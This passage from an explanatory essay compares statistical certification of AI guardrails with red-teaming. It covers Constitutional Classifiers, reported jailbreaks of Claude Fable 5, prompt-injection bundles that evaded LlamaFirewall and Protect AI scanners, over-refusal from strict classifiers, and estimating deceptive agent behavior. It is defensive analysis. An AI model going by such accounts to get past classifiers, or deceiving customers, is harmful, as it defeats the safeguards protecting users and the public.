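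Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a puzzle from Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points in a square. They divide the square into 62,500 cells, small enough that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label. They use the collected data to estimate how likely the next point is to land in each cell, and they test random points in every cell to find its failure rate. Weighting each cell's failure rate by that likelihood gives an overall failure rate of 0.49%. A plain average over the cells is lower, at 0.30%, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where the data is dense.

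Both figures are well below the 1.8% error rate on the ordinary test set, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier is robust. But the figures may be low because the method treats the classifier's own majority verdict as the correct label when a cell contains no data, so such a cell counts as a success even if the classifier is consistently wrong there. Dong and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption if regions of consistent error exist.

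The margin for uncertainty also looks too small. The published upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, but the paper's formula gives about 0.88% with the published variance of 0.000004, unless that variance is really a standard deviation.

A failure rate can show that a system is safe only once someone has said what rate is acceptable and why. Dong and colleagues therefore make the rate part of a safety argument. The argument starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe, then replaces it with the more exact claim that the system meets a list of requirements. A side claim has to justify the list. The engineers then divide the requirements among the components until evidence supports each claim. The bank would need side claims too, for instance that its test requests resemble real ones.

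Their main case is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes and then docks by itself. For each flow of data in the vehicle, they ask what would happen if the data arrived too late or had the wrong value. If the camera's classifier misidentifies an object, the vehicle may come too close to the equipment. A fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into large ones, connects the misidentification to the loss of a safe distance. If the engineers know how often they can tolerate that loss, they can work backward to how often the classifier can be allowed to fail.

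Dong and colleagues did not have that figure. They propose using the record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but warn that the data may be lacking and urge the industry to collect it. The case therefore shows how to construct the argument without reaching a conclusion about the vehicle. Their curves of estimated failure rates show an improvement after adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered inputs. But on a real ground robot that recognized traffic signs, the same kind of training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that it can make a system less reliable overall.

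The method becomes harder to apply as inputs get larger. Cutting two dimensions into 250 parts each produces 62,500 cells, but doing the same to ten dimensions produces about 10²⁴, and one of the vehicle's camera images contains 196,608 numbers. Dong and colleagues compress each image to eight numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a random sample of regions around real images. They then have to assume that errors in the profile and in each region's failure rate are negligible compared with the sampling error. They call these solutions "practical compromises".

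The method would be even harder to apply to a text guardrail, because it relies on an observation that pictures with different correct labels lie well apart in image collections. The questions about "my address" and "her address" suggest that this does not hold for sentences. Attackers can also change the operational profile. If they discover the weakness with joint accounts and increase such requests from 1% to 10% of the bank's traffic, in place of balance queries, the overall failure rate rises from 0.38% to about 2.2% with no change in the guardrail. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile from live data, but this would help only after the attack has begun.

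### What a certified guardrail could guarantee in 2026

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), published in October, certifies the text that a language model and its guardrail produce together. The language model writes its answer in short complete statements, which the paper calls claims. A guardrail model scores the text at the end of each claim, and if the risk is too high, the system rewrites the claim. If the rewrites keep failing, the system randomly changes the language model's stored calculations to push it toward a different answer.

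To certify the system, they run it on a set of test prompts and calculate the average risk score. Standard inequalities give an upper limit on the true average at a chosen level of confidence. For instance, if the average risk on 500 prompts were 5%, the limit at 95% confidence would be just under 8%. They can also start from a tolerable risk and find settings that satisfy it. Kang and colleagues set a target of 10% and tested two Llama 3.1 models on two collections of harmful requests, with attack strings added. The measured risk stayed below the target at every setting they tried.

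This is progress on what Dong and colleagues asked for, because the bound applies to ordinary text and needs no measure of distance between sentences. The theorem, as Kang and colleagues state it, seems to apply to each answer, but the proof bounds only the average over prompts drawn from the same distribution as the tests. They acknowledge that new kinds of attack may undermine the guarantee.

The guardrail model's classifications also determine what counts as "risk." The two generations of Llama Guard in the trust experiment classified most of the prompts differently, so a 10% limit certified with one would guarantee something very different from a 10% limit certified with the other. Kang and colleagues accept that the whole certification depends on the quality of the classifier, so the complaint that Llama Guard lacks a guarantee applies here too.

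They also prove that rewriting claims doesn't distort the model's answers, beyond removing the ones the guardrail rejects. They assume that an unsafe opening makes the whole answer unsafe. That will often be true, but an answer might quote an insult to explain why it is offensive. The proof also leaves out the random disturbance the system uses when it gets stuck.

An answer took about seven seconds, or under five when the system stored its earlier calculations. Generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and was riskier. Kang and colleagues don't report how long the same model takes without protection, so it is unclear how much time the guarantee adds. They also don't report how often the system refuses harmless requests.

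### Large models and open-ended uses

In their position paper on multi-agent systems, Hu and colleagues argue that a verifier can check a language model's reasoning steps without analysing the model's internals. They are responding to many researchers' doubt that formal methods can cope with language models, because the models have too many parameters, behave randomly and are hard to interpret, and agents that interact over time make these problems worse. Their example is a debate protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in which AI systems argue over an answer and the verifier examines only a constant number of critical steps, however long the full reasoning is. An honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

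This reply works for questions that break down into steps with definite answers. These may include whether a joint-account request falls under the bank's rule, but probably not whether a joke is toxic. Even if two debaters narrowed their dispute to a single sentence, the verifier would still need a definition of toxicity. A debate also takes several calls to a model, which is slow for a filter that has to act before the user sees anything. Hu and colleagues don't test the protocol on a guardrail or on anything else.

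They could have given a stronger answer from their own work on smoothing. Smoothing and C-SafeGen's risk bound both rely on a model's outputs, so the number of samples they need doesn't grow with the number of parameters, although each sample from a larger model takes more computation. The objection is therefore convincing against proofs about a large model's internals, but much less convincing against statistical certification. Statistical guarantees do, however, have a margin of error and depend on the samples being representative.

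That dependence leads to the other objection, that a general-purpose model has no bounded domain to certify. Engineers certify a self-driving system for stated conditions, such as certain roads and weather. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from Britain's national program for responsible AI research and a European partner, explains that this approach does not work for large language models because their range of uses is too vast and unpredictable. Nobody can write an operational profile that covers everything people might ask ChatGPT.

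Dong and colleagues advise handling conflicting requirements by limiting each guardrail to a well-defined scenario. That advice also serves as a reply here, and a good one for the bank. The underlying model may be able to write poetry or explain chemistry, but the bank can decide that its chatbot is for accounts and branches, block everything else and certify what remains. Users can still type anything, so the guardrail has to recognize requests outside that domain, and the bank must test and certify that ability too.

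For a company that runs a general assistant, limiting the scenario amounts to conceding the objection. The company could certify separate guardrails for medical, legal and financial questions, but it would need a way to sort incoming requests, and many would fit none of the categories or several at once.

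## How the approach compares with red-teaming

Companies that run general assistants rely heavily on red-teaming. They have people or other models attack the system, then fix whatever weaknesses the attacks reveal. Dong and colleagues, citing 2020 work by Tramer and colleagues, worry that this cycle is endless. When they tried ChatGPT, some known attacks no longer worked, possibly because the developers had updated it, but "jailbreakers" were still deceiving it.

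Something similar happened after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The bypass was minor, since much weaker models could find the same software flaws. But the 99% figure applies only to that technique, the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests, and Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

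### Levels of assurance

Dong and colleagues compare testing methods using a scale from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). The scale runs from 0 to 10, with higher levels meaning stronger guarantees. Dong and colleagues put commonly used attacks at level 1 and some more systematic testing methods at level 5 or 6. They put methods that sample inputs and give a statistical guarantee, such as randomized smoothing, between 7 and 9.

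Some of the methods near the top of the scale are their own, including the reliability assessment they tried on the underwater vehicle, so a neutral grader might have placed them differently. The scale also doesn't account for effort or for what a guarantee covers. An afternoon of casual attacks and a thousand hours of expert ones would both be at level 1. Smoothing would keep its high level even when it certifies that a wrong verdict is stable.

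Despite the low grade, Dong and colleagues still want people to attack guardrails, but they object to treating a failed attack as assurance that the guardrail works. They list attacks under "vulnerability detection" and give examples for every kind of requirement they discuss. For fairness, they cite researchers who measured ChatGPT's social bias in screening applicants for jobs and colleges. For privacy, they cite tests of whether a model will complete a text with someone's personal details. Xiaowei Huang's page at the University of Liverpool lists the group's attacks on neural networks alongside its work on certification.

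The group doesn't insist on exact formal verification. According to Huang's page, it is the "gold standard" but does not scale to production networks, and statistical guarantees are the "practical sweet spot".

### What a clean test result covers

Suppose the bank draws 3,000 requests independently from normal use and the guardrail handles all of them correctly. By the same calculation as for the acceptance test, the bank can claim with 95% confidence that the guardrail fails on no more than about 0.1% of normal requests. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. If the bank gets 100,000 requests a month, this limit allows up to about 100 failures a month.

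Suppose one normal request in a million uses a wording that gets past the guardrail. The 3,000 tests would miss it 99.7% of the time. The bank's claim would still be true, because such a rare wording adds almost nothing to the failure rate. But an attacker who finds the wording can send it a thousand times and collect a thousand addresses. The bound doesn't cover this attack because it applies only to requests that follow the operational profile.

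Three thousand attempts by skilled attackers would be more likely to find the wording. But the bank couldn't use the results to estimate the failure rate for ordinary customers, because attackers choose each attempt in light of the last one. If the attackers found nothing, the bank still wouldn't know the failure rate for the next attacker, who might have more skill or better tools.

### What red-teaming does better

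Red-teaming can find failures that nobody thought to rule out. Anthropic learned this from its Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow. The first version checked requests with one classifier and answers with another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers learned to disguise harmful exchanges so that neither classifier recognized them. Each classifier could have passed a test of its own requirement. A team using the V-model might have planned a test of the two together, but only if somebody had foreseen the problem.

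Red-teamers also test the product as people will use it, with the model's safety training and all its filters in place, so they can see how useful the answers are after a successful attack. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who used either would get past the guardrail but receive worse answers, which a certified bound on the classifier's verdict would not show.

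Red-teamers can also start work without a formal definition of harm, which helps because "toxic" is hard to define. They still need some definition to decide whether an attack has succeeded. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claims to have broken the model's safeguards soon after launch, and Anthropic replies that it was not a real jailbreak.

After the Amazon report, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it requires and how easily others could find it. Dong and colleagues would presumably have wanted much of this in the specification before release.

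### Constitutional Classifiers in numbers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version did about as well on synthetic tests with far fewer refusals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but it needed 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. In a bounty program that paid people to break the system, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a given field.

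The January 2026 successor adds only about 1% to the computation required. Its first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the language model already produces internally as it writes. The probe checks all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, which assesses the request and the answer together. The system then combines both scores. The bank could not copy this design if it rented a closed model, because the probe needs access to the model's internals.

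Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs by asking people to extract answers to eight questions about such weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
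| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. One of them found the single high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

The final design has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the vulnerability counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and even if the attempts were independent, there would be one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that judging the whole exchange helps.

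The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is only about a third, and both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates. The 0.05% counts all refusals, including correct ones, so the rate of false refusals may be lower.

The results depend even more on who is attacking. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a later attack was getting past the deployed classifiers on three Claude models in 92–100% of tests. This supports Dong and colleagues' view that even a very large red-teaming effort provides limited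 assurance.

Anthropic has since made its safeguards stricter. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty on Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, which produced no universal jailbreaks and two that worked on particular tasks. The stricter safeguards also caused more false refusals. At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions triggered them on average, and acknowledged that some of the flagged requests would be harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" switched the user to a weaker model, though Anthropic soon fixed that case.

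Anthropic then consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, an approach that Dong and colleagues would recognize (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%. The better specification thus reduced these interruptions, but the company still relied on testing to check the result. The latest version, Fable 5.2, came out in November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

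### An outside comparison

Most of these figures come from the company that makes the classifiers. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (November 2026) reports a small outside test of two other guardrails, the scanner in LlamaFirewall, which uses Meta's PromptGuard 2 model, and a classifier from Protect AI. Both look for text meant to take control of a language model. The researchers gave them 19 bundles of files containing attacks on AI agents, along with three obvious jailbreak attempts as controls. Both caught all three controls and none of the bundles.

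A developer who had tried only the obvious attacks would have thought that both guardrails worked. But the test is weak evidence of how often they fail in use. The researchers joined the files in each bundle and, at least for the Protect AI classifier, cut the text off after 512 tokens (short pieces of text), so the classifier may never have received some of the attacks. Nineteen bundles is also a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random from real attacks, a guardrail that caught none of them could still have a true detection rate of up to 15%, at 95% confidence.

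### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act makes red-teaming compulsory for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has been able to evaluate the models itself and fine their providers since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month.

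The Act treats high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, more like other regulated products. Before putting one on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and robustness. The provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, which is close to what Dong and colleagues recommend. For most of the uses the Act lists, providers carry out the assessment themselves.

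These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A chatbot that only reports balances would probably not count as high-risk, but one that assessed customers for loans would. The bank would then have to choose and justify a threshold, although the Act would not require the kind of certified bound that smoothing provides.

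### Estimating rare failures

A University of Liverpool project may bring the two approaches closer together. The university lists *Rare Event Estimation Algorithms for AI Agents* for 2026–2027, led by Huang and supported by the UK AI Security Institute and a British research council. Dong does not appear in the listing. According to Huang's university page, the project will apply rare event estimation algorithms to jailbreaks and to socially deceptive behavior by AI agents.

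Ordinary sampling is a poor way to measure very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million requests, the bank would need about three million tests without a failure. Statisticians have two standard ways to reduce this number.

One method is importance sampling, which tests risky cases more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. In the earlier example, joint-account requests made up 1% of the bank's traffic and the guardrail failed on 20% of them. In 1,000 ordinary tests, the bank would see about ten such requests and two failures. If it made half of the tests joint-account requests, it would see about 100 failures. It would then count each as one-fiftieth of a failure, because it had tested these requests at 50 times their normal frequency. This gives an estimate of about 2 failures per 1,000 requests, the same on average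 as ordinary testing but much more precise.

The other method, splitting, divides a rare failure into stages. Suppose an agent reaches a harmful action only after six stages, and one run in ten gets through each stage, so the chance of the whole sequence is one in a million. A tester can start 1,000 runs, keep those that get through the first stage, start 1,000 new runs from there, and repeat for each later stage. This takes about 6,000 partial runs instead of millions of complete ones.

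Red-teamers could help with both methods by finding the risky cases and the stages that lead to a failure. The methods would then estimate how often to expect that failure in use, which red-teaming findings do not currently show.

The rate of deceptive behavior is probably easier to estimate than the rate of jailbreaks, because an agent might deceive a customer during ordinary work, which the bank can record. With jailbreaks, the attacker chooses the requests, so there is no fixed rate to estimate. Researchers could instead estimate the chance that an attacker with certain tools succeeds within, say, 10,000 attempts, but they would have to update that estimate whenever attackers got better tools.
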